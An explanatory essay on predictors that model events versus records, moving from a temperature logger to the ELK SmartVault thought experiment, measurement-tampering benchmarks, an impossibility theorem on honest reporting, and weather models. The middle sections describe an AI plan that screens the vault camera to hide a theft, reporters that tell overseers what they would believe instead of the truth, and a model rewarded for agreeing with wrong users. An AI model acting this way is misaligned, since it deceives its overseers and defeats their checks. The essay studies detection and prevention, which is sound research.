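# When predicting events and predicting records give different answers

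## Two predictors that agree on ordinary data

A predictive model learns from records of events, not from the events themselves. A weather model learns from station logs, and a language model learns from text that people wrote and others collected. Most records are right, so a model that predicts what will happen usually gives the same answer as a model that predicts what someone will record. The answers differ when a record is wrong, missing or invented. Anyone who treats a model's output as information about the world then needs to know whether the model predicts events or records, and AI safety researchers study the question for that reason.

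For example, a temperature logger on an outside wall measures the air once an hour and writes the number to a file. The air has some temperature whether or not the logger works. That temperature is a hidden state, or latent variable, which is a fact about the world that the file gives evidence of but does not show directly. The recording process is everything between the air and the file, including the sensor, the battery, the software that rounds the number and the technician who later deletes lines that look odd.

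A model trained on the file could predict either the actual air temperature in the next hour or the number that will appear in the file. A *world-modeling predictor* outputs what happens or, where the data are text, what an accurate report would say. A *record-modeling predictor* outputs what will be recorded, including the errors, gaps and fabrications that the recording process introduces.

The relation between them fits on one line. Write c for everything the predictor has seen so far, s for the state of the world (the air, and also whether the box is working) and r for the next entry in the file. The world-modeling predictor works out P(s | c), the probability of each state, and reports the part about the air. The record-modeling predictor outputs

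P(r | c) = Σₛ P(r | s) × P(s | c).

The first factor in the sum describes the recording process by giving the probability of each entry in each state. The second is the same estimate of the world. If the box never fails, the entry always equals the temperature and the two outputs are the same. An input for which the outputs differ is a *divergence case*.

### The "camera" behind a language model

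For a language model, the recording process is longer and harder to picture. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) studies how people might safely use language models as predictors. It calls the recording process a "camera", meaning any operation that maps the world to a distribution of data. A language model's camera includes what people put on the internet, then the scraping and filtering of those pages, and finally the software that cuts the remaining text into tokens, the word fragments that the model reads and predicts. The model cannot learn about anything that cannot pass through all of these steps.

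The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) documents one such recording process, for a family of models whose developers published their data as well as the models. They began with 252.6 billion web documents, and filtering and deduplication left 9.7 billion. The mix for the main stage of training held 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources. A record here is a document that somebody wrote and posted, that a crawler found and that the filters let through. A record-modeling predictor therefore predicts what the filters keep as well as what people write. If the filters always delete a certain kind of page, the predictor gives that kind almost no probability, however common it is on the web.

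This training produces a *base model*, a language model trained only to predict text and not yet trained to act as an assistant. The text need not all be natural. After the main stage, the Olmo 3 developers trained on 100 billion more tokens, which included a good deal of material for mathematics, code, question answering and instruction following. Still, the two definitions fit base models best. Assistant training rewards answers for qualities other than matching a record, and its usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hubinger and colleagues are themselves unsure that prediction is still the best description of a model after that step.

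A *training cutoff* is the date after which no text entered a model's training data. For Olmo 3's web pages, it is 31 December 2024. A single date doesn't fully describe where a model's knowledge ends. *Claude Fable 5.1*, a reference page from the AI company Anthropic, lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is fullest. Both fall in June 2026 for that model. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the data in July 2025. Such a gap is to be expected, because people go on writing about an event long after it happens, and the last months before a cutoff have had little time to collect text. *Dated Data* (2024) estimated cutoffs separately for particular resources, such as Wikipedia, and found that they often differed from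 the dates developers reported. New web crawls contain many old pages, and deduplication misses many outdated copies of the same article.

In text, the difference between state and record is the difference between a claim being true and someone having made it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling the data to show this difference. Each item would be marked either as a factual observation (a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement) or as a communication act, meaning that a named source said something at a given time. In one of the paper's examples, a Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates constantly upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset would record only that the FAQ stated this. Whether the claim is true is a latent variable, and the predictor should give it a negligible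 probability of being true because it conflicts with nearly everything else in the data. The design also has separate variables for which statements were collected, so it models the recording process separately.

Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the labeling step but no finished algorithm, and ordinary language model training has no such step. The FAQ's sentence enters the training data as unlabeled text. Suppose a base model is then given the opening of the FAQ's answer to why things fall. A record-modeling predictor would continue with the upward acceleration, while a world-modeling predictor would continue with gravity.

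### The temperature logger in numbers

The logger is simple enough that we can work out in full how strongly training favors one predictor over the other. Suppose the logger fails in 1 hour of every 1,000 and writes 0.0 when it does. Suppose also that it hangs somewhere with warm summers, so that a true reading of 0.0 °C in any given July hour has a probability of one in a million. Both predictors assign the correct probability, p(x), to each air temperature x. Training scores both against the file because there is no other data.

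The usual score is the logarithmic loss. A predictor that gave probability q to the entry that appeared has a loss of −ln q, measured in *nats*. One predictor's loss on an entry is one nat lower than another's if it gave that entry e (about 2.72) times as much probability. Language model training uses the same score for each token.

| Kind of hour | Share of hours | World-modeling probability of the entry | Record-modeling probability of the entry | Lead of the record-modeling predictor |
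|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box works, entry is x | 0.999 | p(x) | 0.999 × p(x) | −0.001 nats |
| Box fails, entry is 0.0 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 | +6.9 nats |

In an hour when the box fails, the world-modeling predictor gives the entry only its true-weather probability of one in a million. The record-modeling predictor adds the one-in-a-thousand chance of a failure, so it gives the entry about 1,001 times as much probability, and its log loss is lower by ln 1,001, or 6.9 nats. Because its probabilities must still sum to one, it gives every other reading 0.999 times the probability that the world-modeling predictor does. This raises its log loss by −ln 0.999, or 0.001 nats, in every hour when the box works.

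The record-modeling predictor's average lead is then 0.001 × 6.9 − 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.006 nats per hour, which may not show over a short file. July has 744 hours, and the box has a 0.999⁷⁴⁴, or about 47%, chance of getting through all of them without failing. In such a month the world-modeling predictor finishes ahead by roughly three quarters of a nat. A single failure would reverse this, and over many summers the small average lead adds up to put the record-modeling predictor clearly ahead, even though it has no more information about the air.

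Now let the technician take out the failed hours before training. Every entry that remains came from a working sensor, the right probabilities for the file are simply p(x), and the lead is zero. The training score no longer favors either predictor, so which one the model comes to resemble depends on how training settles questions that the data leave open. (A cruder technician who deletes every 0.0, whatever its cause, leaves the record-modeling predictor a lead of one millionth of a nat per hour, because it can now rule out a value that the air very occasionally takes.)

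This kind of cleaning is routine. *Comprehensive Automated Quality Assurance of Daily Surface Observations* (Durre, Menne and colleagues, 2010) describes the 19 automatic tests that the US National Climatic Data Center runs on its worldwide archive of daily weather records. One of them, the "naught check", flags any day whose maximum and minimum temperatures are both 0 °C or, at stations run by the United States, both 0 °F, because people sometimes enter zero as a code for a missing value. Together the tests flag 3.6 million of more than 1.5 billion values as errors, or 0.24%, and only 1–2% of the flagged values are valid. The unflagged values would contain few false zeros, so training on them would give a model little evidence that instruments produce false zeros.

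We can also use these figures to infer what happened from what was recorded. In a million July hours, the logger fails in about 1,000 and records 0.0 each time, while the air is actually at 0.0 in about one. About 1,000 of the roughly 1,001 zeros in the file are therefore failures, so the probability that the logger has failed, given a July reading of 0.0, is about 0.999.

### What a predictor of records has to model

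Like a world-modeling predictor, a predictor of the file needs the backward inference. Suppose the file contains 24.1, 24.6, 0.0, and the task is to predict the next entry. A predictor that treated the zero as a real temperature would forecast a freezing afternoon and score badly. The best forecast treats the zero as a fault and continues from 24.6. To make that forecast, the predictor has to estimate both the air temperature and whether the box is working.

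Hubinger and colleagues make a general version of this argument. A good predictor of camera images has to model the camera, because every observation comes through it, and the rest of the world, because any part of it may later affect the camera. What an author writes likewise depends on the author's surroundings, so a predictor of text has to model those surroundings as well as the author. Hubinger and colleagues expect such a predictor to model remote things in less detail, since modeling them fully improves token prediction very little. If they are right, the two predictors may contain almost the same information about the world and still give different outputs, so a wrong answer would be poor evidence that a model lacked the information needed for the right one.

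Experiments support a limited version of this. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a small artificial process that moves among hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, so it has a state and a record in the sense used here. The researchers designed 30 of the 40 for the study, so the language models are unlikely to have seen those 30 in training. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off.

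A linear regression on the models' internal activations recovered the *belief state*, the correct probability of each hidden state given the letters so far, with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The models also used the belief state to make their predictions. Predictions got much worse when the researchers overwrote that part of the activations with an unrelated belief, but stayed about as good as before when they wrote in the correct one. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, predicted only about as accurately as a rule that looks back some 2 to 11 letters, although its activations usually held enough information to do better.

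Such a result is limited in what it can establish about the world, though. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), an earlier study that found belief states in small networks, points out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same stream of symbols. A predictor of symbols can improve its predictions by representing hidden structure that affects future symbols, but not by distinguishing between two worlds that would leave identical records.

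A model trained to predict records may not learn even the structure that does affect them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted trajectories accurately, including those in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. The forces it produced did not follow Newton's law or any other sensible law, and the apparent law changed with the sample of solar systems. The model could predict the positions in the record without working out the forces, which were not in the record.

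Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, studied the same problem and got a different result by changing the design. They gave the transformer positions as continuous numbers, where Vafa and colleagues had sorted them into 7,000 bins per axis, and they added noise to the training sequences so that small errors would not build up. The transformer then learned to fit ellipses, much as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, it developed an internal representation of the force. Both versions predict orbits, so accurate records in the output don't show how much of the mechanism the model represents. The claim that the two predictors share their knowledge is therefore safest for facts that a predictor needs.

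### When a difference can be observed

Telling the two predictors apart in a real model requires an input on which their outputs differ. It also requires either an independent check, meaning a way to learn what happened without relying on the record in question, or some other visible sign of which prediction the model made. A divergence case that meets both conditions is an *observable divergence*.

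With the original logger, if the model reports its probabilities, one can tell whether it accounts for the fault by checking the probability it gives to a reading of 0.0 for an hour in July. One in a thousand means that it does, and one in a million means that it does not. This check does not require knowing the actual temperature.

This stops working if the box has a different fault. If it repeats its last good reading when it fails, the model forecasts 24.6, the file shows 24.6, and the forecast counts as correct. A second thermometer on the same wall might show that a storm had cooled the air to 17. But a world-modeling predictor that failed to foresee the storm would also have forecast 24.6, so a single hour can't distinguish ignorance of the weather from prediction of the file. Many hours can, if the forecasts miss the actual air temperature when the box is stuck and the model had enough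 information to get it right.

A check may also be independent of only some steps in the recording process. To find out whether their tests had flagged real errors, Durre and colleagues looked at scans of the observers' original paper forms. A form can reveal a typing mistake in the digital file, but it won't reveal a bad thermometer unless the observer left a note. For that, they could compare neighboring stations. Sometimes no check exists. In certain countries and periods, observers entered summer hail in the snowfall field, and the files don't mark which entries are hail. It is often practically impossible to tell a real hailstorm from a recording error, and a model's prediction for such a day can't be classed as predicting the event or predicting the record.

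Ordinary data will rarely supply the input that the first condition requires. The forum edition of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) stresses that a model could extend its camera beyond the training data in many ways that all fit that data equally well. It might have learned to predict whatever appears on a fixed set of websites between 2015 and 2022, or it might weigh every data stream that could have produced its input. A low training loss does not distinguish these, so a tester has to look for a case in which they disagree.

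A predictor of events and a predictor of records can disagree when a thief has tampered with the camera in a vault that holds a diamond, or when training text contains wrong answers or forgeries. They can also disagree when a record is missing because a satellite went silent, no agency collected a statistic, or an illness never reached a medical file. Even when the data has no faults, a prompt can make the two predictors disagree by describing something that did not happen or by having a date after the training cutoff.

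## A tampered camera in a vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment about supervising AI systems. In it, a building called the SmartVault uses many sensors and machines to protect a diamond from thieves. The machines can work together in more ways than a person can follow, so an AI system operates them. Given the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, a predictor outputs the footage that the camera will show if the system carries those actions out. People judge whether predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage gets a high score.

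Nobody in this arrangement checks the room itself, so a plan that loses the diamond scores as well as one that keeps it, as long as the camera still shows a diamond. The Alignment Research Center, which published the thought experiment, gives a simple example in *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge"). A robber puts a screen in front of the camera, plays a movie of the room with the diamond in it, and takes the diamond.

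Suppose a plan of this kind has a 95% chance that the diamond is stolen and the screen works, a 4% chance that the diamond is stolen but the screen slips and the camera shows an empty pedestal, and a 1% chance that the theft fails and the diamond stays in view. A world-modeling predictor with these estimates gives the diamond a 1% chance of still being in the vault. A record-modeling predictor with the same estimates gives a 96% chance that the footage will show a diamond on its pedestal, because the camera shows one both when the screen works and when the theft fails. The SmartVault's predictor gives the 96% because it learned to predict footage.

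The temperature logger's faults are random, but failures in the vault result from selection. The system compares a great many plans and keeps the ones with the best-looking footage, so a plan that fools the camera can win even if only one in a million does. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install more cameras, including cameras that watch each other, but they don't want to depend on this. It may stop working against plans that are sophisticated enough, and they think it is dangerous in itself to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI.

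They would rather question the predictor. The predictor apparently has to take the screen into account to forecast the movie on it, so in some sense it "knows" that the camera no longer shows the room. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report such facts.

However, an accurate predictor might not contain the fact. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, considers a plan that tampers with every sensor and feeds in the readings that would have appeared if the system had done nothing. A predictor could arrive at those readings by modeling an undisturbed vault with the diamond in it. Reporting that model faithfully would still mean reporting that the diamond is safe. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raises the related possibility that a sophisticated predictor cannot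 tell real events from tampered sensors, so no training could make it answer honestly. The post calls this situation extremely weird. Most work on the problem assumes that the predictor contains the information and focuses on how to extract it.

### Two ways to answer the same question

Christiano and colleagues call the component that answers questions the *reporter*. It is a second output attached to the predictor and uses the same internal calculations. Developers train it on situations in which people can be sure what happened, for instance because a weak AI chose the actions. These situations can include tampering if it is obvious. The developers hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when people can no longer check.

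This training could produce either of two reporters. To describe them precisely, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which an arrow means that one variable depends on another. Their variables may differ. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

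The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It finds the predictor's location for the diamond, determines which of the person's categories contains that location, and answers accordingly. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and calculates what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
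|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a screen playing a movie | A diamond | No | Yes |

The theft behind the screen is the only case in the table where predicting events and predicting records give different answers. Training can't include this case with the right label, because a person who watches that video answers "yes".

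The answers that people give are a record, and the person watching the video is part of the recording process. The human simulator is a record-modeling predictor of those answers. The direct translator reports the predictor's own estimate of the room, so it is as close to a world-modeling predictor as the predictor's information allows. The losses compare as they did for the logger. If the training data include a theft behind a screen labeled "yes", the human simulator gets the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. If the developers keep only cases that people judged correctly, the two reporters give the same answer to every training question and so have the same loss, as with the file from which the technician had removed the failed hours.

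Developers could still add a penalty that applies to the human simulator but not to the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for such ideas, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. It also published counterexamples to the main types of proposals.

One prizewinning idea involves a series of thefts in which the screen goes up faster each time, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers about both, but the human simulator's answer flips from "no" to "yes". A penalty on abrupt changes in answers would favor the direct translator if developers could measure how much the world had changed. The obvious measure is the change in the predictor's internal state, but a small change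 in that state can represent a large change in the world. For example, if a predictor describes the world in something like sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes the world it describes.

Another proposal would reward reporters for giving different answers in situations with identical footage, as the direct translator does. A reporter could earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the worlds that a person would find consistent with the video.

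Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they can describe a plausible model that would defeat it. Their counterexamples are therefore not evidence that training usually produces human simulators. They say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

### Sensors that do not exist

Better records might make the reporter's honesty less important. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers installing extra cameras and microphones whose readings the predictor does not have to predict, and showing those readings to the people who label the training examples. These people would notice more tampering. But the reporter could still be a human simulator, because it could learn to predict the extra readings and answer as a person who had seen all of them would.

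A bolder proposal is to predict the readings of sensors that nobody installed. Developers would put many kinds of sensor in randomly chosen places and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. For any plan, they could then have the model predict the readings of a camera behind the robber's screen or a scale under the pedestal. If this worked, people could use a model of records as a model of the world, inspecting the vault from every angle without installing more sensors.

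Every description in the training data belongs to a sensor that somebody built. A model that can work out which sensors are in the building can therefore fit this data in two ways. It can learn what a sensor matching the description would measure, or it can learn what will appear in the dataset after someone types the description in. For real sensors, both give the same answer. But if the description is of a scale that isn't there, the second kind of model has no reason to output a weight, and might output static or an empty file. The Alignment Research Center thinks this may well be the most natural behavior for a predictor that understands the world well. To give the intended answer, the model would have to reason about a situation it has strong evidence against, which no training example required.

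The center's other objection concerns a reading that looks normal, which is harder to catch than static. Suppose the AI plans to search the building for sensors and tamper with each one it finds. If there had been a scale under the pedestal, the AI would have tampered with it too, so the correct answer to "What would the scale have shown?" is the weight of a diamond.

Developers could try to prevent this by editing the training data, replacing readings from tampered sensors with readings from intact ones. The model might then learn to predict the output of that editing procedure, and the data would contain no corrections for tampering the developers never noticed.

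### Three measurements of one diamond

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the thought experiment into a real experiment. The vault is a list in a short Python program, and it initially contains an object called Diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" each run code that may add, remove or replace objects. The program then prints three measurements: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a text description of the contents, which should include the word "Diamond". A language model reads the program and predicts whether each measurement will indicate a diamond.

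The measurements are the record, and the event is whether a Diamond object is still in the list. In one program, the robber removes the diamond, but the protector has already added a rock that is just as hard and rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description. All three measurements then indicate a diamond. Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*. In a *real positive*, the measurements indicate a diamond and the diamond is there. The researchers control the programs, so they can check every case independently of the measurements.

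The programs come from 29 easy templates, which never lead to tampering, and 76 hard ones, which can. *Trusted* examples use only the easy templates and represent situations that people fully understand. *Untrusted* examples use both kinds. The training set had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% were real positives, 10% were fake positives, 35% had three negative measurements, and 15% had a mixture of positive and negative ones. A detection method may use the programs, the measurements and the knowledge of which programs are trusted, but not the true state of the vault in the untrusted ones.

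Three more datasets have the same structure. The table shows how accurately a model learned to predict whether all the measurements would be positive. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Dataset | Outcome of interest | Measurements | Score for predicting the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
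| Diamond in a vault | A Diamond object is still in the list | Shine, hardness, text description | 0.93 |
| Generated stories | The AI in a story makes its profit target | What an auditor learns from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | 0.91 |
| Text properties | A passage meets a stated condition | Whether a rewritten version has positive emotions, predictions or a movie reference | 0.75 |
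| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | The results of 5 to 10 tests | 0.80 |

The independent check is weaker for the stories than for the diamonds, because the stories are fiction and the "truth" about them is the judgment of one language model, OpenAI's GPT-4. It answered both what the auditor would find and whether the money was really in the account.

Roger and colleagues compared four elaborate methods with two simpler baselines. One baseline trains a model on trusted examples alone, and the other uses the confidence of a model trained to predict the measurements on all examples. Nothing in either baseline directly favors predicting whether the diamond is present over predicting what the measurements show.

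The most successful method overall, *probing for evidence of tampering*, learns from failed tampering attempts. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another does not, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The researchers took a model that predicts measurements and trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to distinguish these mixed cases from trusted examples. They then applied the probe to untrusted cases in which every measurement was positive. The probe is trained without labeled examples of successful tampering, but it can still detect successful tampering if it and failed tampering produce similar activations.

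The other three methods use different clues:

- Dirtiness probing trains a probe to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
- Probing after concept erasure first removes the direction in the activations that carries the combined measurement, so that the probe cannot simply read off the record. It then trains the probe on trusted examples.
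- Exclusion fine-tuning trains the model to predict the combined measurement on everything except untrusted positives, while it continues to learn the individual measurements on all examples. The aim is for the combined prediction to depend on the diamond and not on signs of tampering.

Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. On the diamond programs, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. The researchers could also choose a workable cutoff without seeing the true labels. They aimed to let 5% of fake positives through, and the two probes let through 3.8% and 3.5%. A version of exclusion fine-tuning that left out part of the procedure scored 0.90, so the reasoning that led to the method probably doesn't explain why it works.

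The ceiling for these scores is the score of a probe trained on the true state of the vault. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close other methods get to it. They write that no method comes close when they describe the diamond results, but they list four that do in their summary table and write in their discussion that some almost match it. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the forum post about the same work, more cautiously says that no technique comes close to training on the truth.

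Results on the other datasets were worse. For the stories, the three probing methods beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling, which was nearly perfect. Some probes trained on trusted stories scored below 0.5, meaning they ranked fake positives above real ones more often than not. For text properties, probing for evidence of tampering was notably better than the baselines but not close to the ceiling. For function correctness, no method clearly improved on the simplest baselines.

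This may be partly because the text properties and function correctness datasets contain no failed tampering attempts to learn from. A program that passes three tests and fails two is usually just wrong, so its mixed results aren't evidence that anyone interfered with the tests. The models also predicted the measurements rather poorly in these datasets, and a model that can't predict the record may not represent the facts behind it.

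The best method, a probe on a measurement predictor, failed on one variant of the stories. In this variant, the researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would be inconsistent and whether there would be evidence of tampering. They suggest that the probe may learn whether an overseer would find evidence of tampering, and not whether tampering took place. This is the same mistake the human simulator makes, which the probe was meant to catch. Training an entire model to predict evidence of tampering worked much better on this variant, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95.

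Roger and colleagues accept that asking a chat model whether the diamond is there would solve at least some of their datasets. They expect this to fail when a model can extract more from the data than people can, because no training text pairs such a question with an answer that required superhuman understanding. The model would be more likely to output what people would believe.

These experiments are now three years old, and their largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about what current models represent. The datasets were also fixed, so no AI was choosing actions to get past the detector, whereas the search in the SmartVault would favor any plan that did. Still, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, by the benchmark's developers, argues that tampering is more tractable than the general problem of training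 a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels. One reason, given in their 2023 paper, is that failed tampering may leave inconsistent measurements behind. Other kinds of hidden knowledge need not leave such a trace.

A more recent method tries to change what the model learns from imperfect labels. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, attach a description of the evaluator to each training example, and when the model is in use, they describe a better evaluator than any in training. In one test, a model checked one-digit sums and earned reward for agreeing with users who were wrong, and the description stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the description was of an evaluator who could not be swayed, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums on average, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training. The average covers nine training runs, of which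 six responded strongly to the description and three hardly at all.

In the vault, the method would involve training the model with the label "a person who sees only the footage" and then asking it on behalf of a person who sees everything. That person is hypothetical, like the scale under the pedestal, and the truth is much harder for a model to work out here than in one-digit addition. Harris and colleagues did not run the tampering benchmarks. For now, the evidence supports detection where tampering is often botched and the model predicts the measurements well, and gives little reason to rely on it elsewhere.

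### Perfect feedback and no guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that correct feedback cannot by itself guarantee an honest model. They still hope to see further work, including practical training methods and benchmarks.

They describe training with a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects in which some variables are decisions and others are the scores that training maximizes. In their main example, an AI receives a weather report with temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody measures it, so the training score cannot depend on it directly and the graph has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

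Whether a variable is latent depends on who is asking. Neptune was latent for astronomers who inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it became observable for Johann Galle when he pointed a telescope at it in September 1846. A variable can also be latent for two parties when one is better at inferring it. For example, a drone's AI and its operator may receive the same laser scan, but only the AI can use it to estimate the shapes of nearby objects. Eliciting latent knowledge is concerned with variables that are latent for the person asking the question.

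An answer is *truthful* if it gives the variable's actual value. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the AI's own model of the world makes most probable. If Y is the variable, o is what the AI observes and P_A is the probability according to its own model, then the honest answer is

the value y for which P_A(Y = y | o) is greatest.

A soccer referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make a call that is honest and false.

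Friedl and colleagues consider AI systems that are *robustly capable*, meaning that they give the best-scoring answers in every situation under consideration, including when conditions change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", but answers are scored against observations from another station. A robustly capable system that learns of the fault stops repeating the gauge's reading and infers the wind from the other measurements. If answers were scored against the jammed gauge instead, the system would answer "no wind".

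Several assumptions make the developers' task easier than it would be in practice. The AI and the developers describe the world with the same variables, every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables, and the AI is never wrong about what it observes. The evaluator who scores the answers has a correct model of the world but incomplete information. These assumptions remove the need to translate between different Bayes nets, which Christiano and colleagues regard as a central difficulty.

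According to one theorem, if an evaluator makes *learnable* mistakes in training, every robustly capable system gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own best guess. A mistake is learnable if, given what the AI observes, the most probable truth differs from the most probable verdict. The theorem holds for almost all diagrams in which the answer affects only the score and changing conditions can change which answers are best. Occasional random errors are not learnable because they don't change the most probable verdict. The temperature logger's faults would be harmless under this rule, but not under the logarithmic loss, which scores the whole distribution instead of a single best guess.

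The impossibility theorem supposes that the evaluator makes no mistakes at all in training but would make some elsewhere. Write D for the AI's answer, Y for the truth and E for the evaluator's verdict. The proof compares two goals:

- an honest goal, which gives 1 point when D is the most probable value of Y and 0 otherwise;
- a simulating goal, which gives 1 point when D = E and 0 otherwise.

Throughout training, the most probable verdict is also the most probable truth, so the same answers are best for both goals. A system that is as good as possible at the simulating goal in every situation therefore gets the best possible training score, and its training answers don't distinguish it from an honest system. But by assumption the evaluator errs in some situation outside training, such as a theft behind a screen, and there the system gives the evaluator's wrong answer. A training strategy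 that doesn't favor one robustly capable system over another may therefore produce this one, however accurate its feedback was.

The theorem depends heavily on the condition of indifference. Friedl and colleagues count a strategy as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The theorem does not give a probability that the simulator will result, and it would not apply to a training process that could be shown to favor honest systems. Harris and colleagues review two findings that could support some optimism. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions first, and strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoid some of the errors in those labels. Neither finding establishes that honest reporting is the simpler function, and several of the counterexamples to the prize proposals work in cases where simulating a person is simpler and faster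 than translating the predictor's variables.

The theorem also does not rule out feedback that depends on more than a system's answers. If developers could read an AI's beliefs from its activations, they could reward it for reporting them, even on questions whose answers they could not check. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing such feedback with interpretability methods, which study a model's internal workings, but leave this to future work. Developers would first have to establish that the method reads the AI's beliefs about the room and not its prediction of what an observer would think. Using activations does not guarantee success, since the probe that failed on the annotated stories used them too.

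## Satellites that go silent and a statistic that was never collected

In the vault example, the camera keeps recording but the record is false. Records can also stop. Satellites wear out, and in October 2025 a US government shutdown halted the collection of consumer prices. Weather and rents keep changing when nobody measures them, so a world-modeling predictor still has something to predict. A record-modeling predictor has to predict what will appear in place of the missing measurement, which may be a blank, a late figure or a number supplied by a rule.

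### Two ways to train a weather model

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has trained models of both kinds for the same atmosphere. It also runs a physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). A physics-based forecast starts from an estimate of the whole atmosphere, called an *analysis*, which ECMWF makes by combining recent observations with an earlier short forecast. This procedure is called data assimilation. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) explains that a *reanalysis* applies one fixed version of the procedure to decades of old observations. ECMWF's reanalysis is called ERA5. Where observations are sparse, the physics-based model fills the gaps, and *Learning from nature* (2025) points out that a model trained on the result learns those physical relationships along with the weather.

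*AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained this way, on ERA5 and on ECMWF's operational analyses. The model takes in a gridded state of the atmosphere and outputs a later one. ECMWF made it operational on 25 February 2025, and *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that it outperforms the physics-based model for the vast majority of variables and lead times.

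ECMWF's other model, GraphDOP, doesn't use the analysis. *AI-DOP*, an ECMWF newsletter article by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues from the winter of 2025/26, explains how it works. GraphDOP takes in 12 hours of readings from satellites, weather stations, balloons and other instruments and learns to output the readings of the next 12 hours. An encoder turns the input into 1,024 numbers at each point of a global grid, a processor moves those numbers forward in time, and a decoder turns them back into readings.

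This is close to the formula for a record-modeling predictor. The encoder and processor estimate the state of the world, and the decoder describes how each instrument would record that state. The main difference is that GraphDOP outputs one value for each reading instead of a probability for every possible value.

Neither model fits its definition perfectly. An analysis is a record produced by the assimilation system, so AIFS predicts the weather only to the extent that the analyses are right. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that analyses have known biases and inaccuracies. Its model still uses analyses but also takes in and predicts direct observations, and it sets a new state of the art for probabilistic forecasts.

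GraphDOP can predict readings that nobody will take, because its decoder needs only a description of the reading, such as the time, coordinates, pressure level and viewing angle. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) shows it forecasting high-altitude winds worldwide, including in areas with no direct wind observations. The Alignment Research Center worried that a model queried about a scale that isn't there might output static or an empty file, but GraphDOP outputs a wind value even where there is no instrument. One likely reason is that its training scores it only on readings that exist, so it can't learn that a reading will be missing. It predicts what an instrument would record if there were one, and its operators have to decide where and when to request predictions.

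### Scores and instrument bias

Boucher and colleagues compared GraphDOP with the physics-based model for June 2022, checking both against measurements from stations, balloons and similar instruments. In the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, GraphDOP's typical error for air temperature two meters above the ground started at 1.8 K, against 2.4 K for the physics-based model at the same resolution. GraphDOP kept its lead until day 4 for temperature and until day 10 for wind at ten meters. Higher in the atmosphere, the two models were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, and after that the physics-based model was better.

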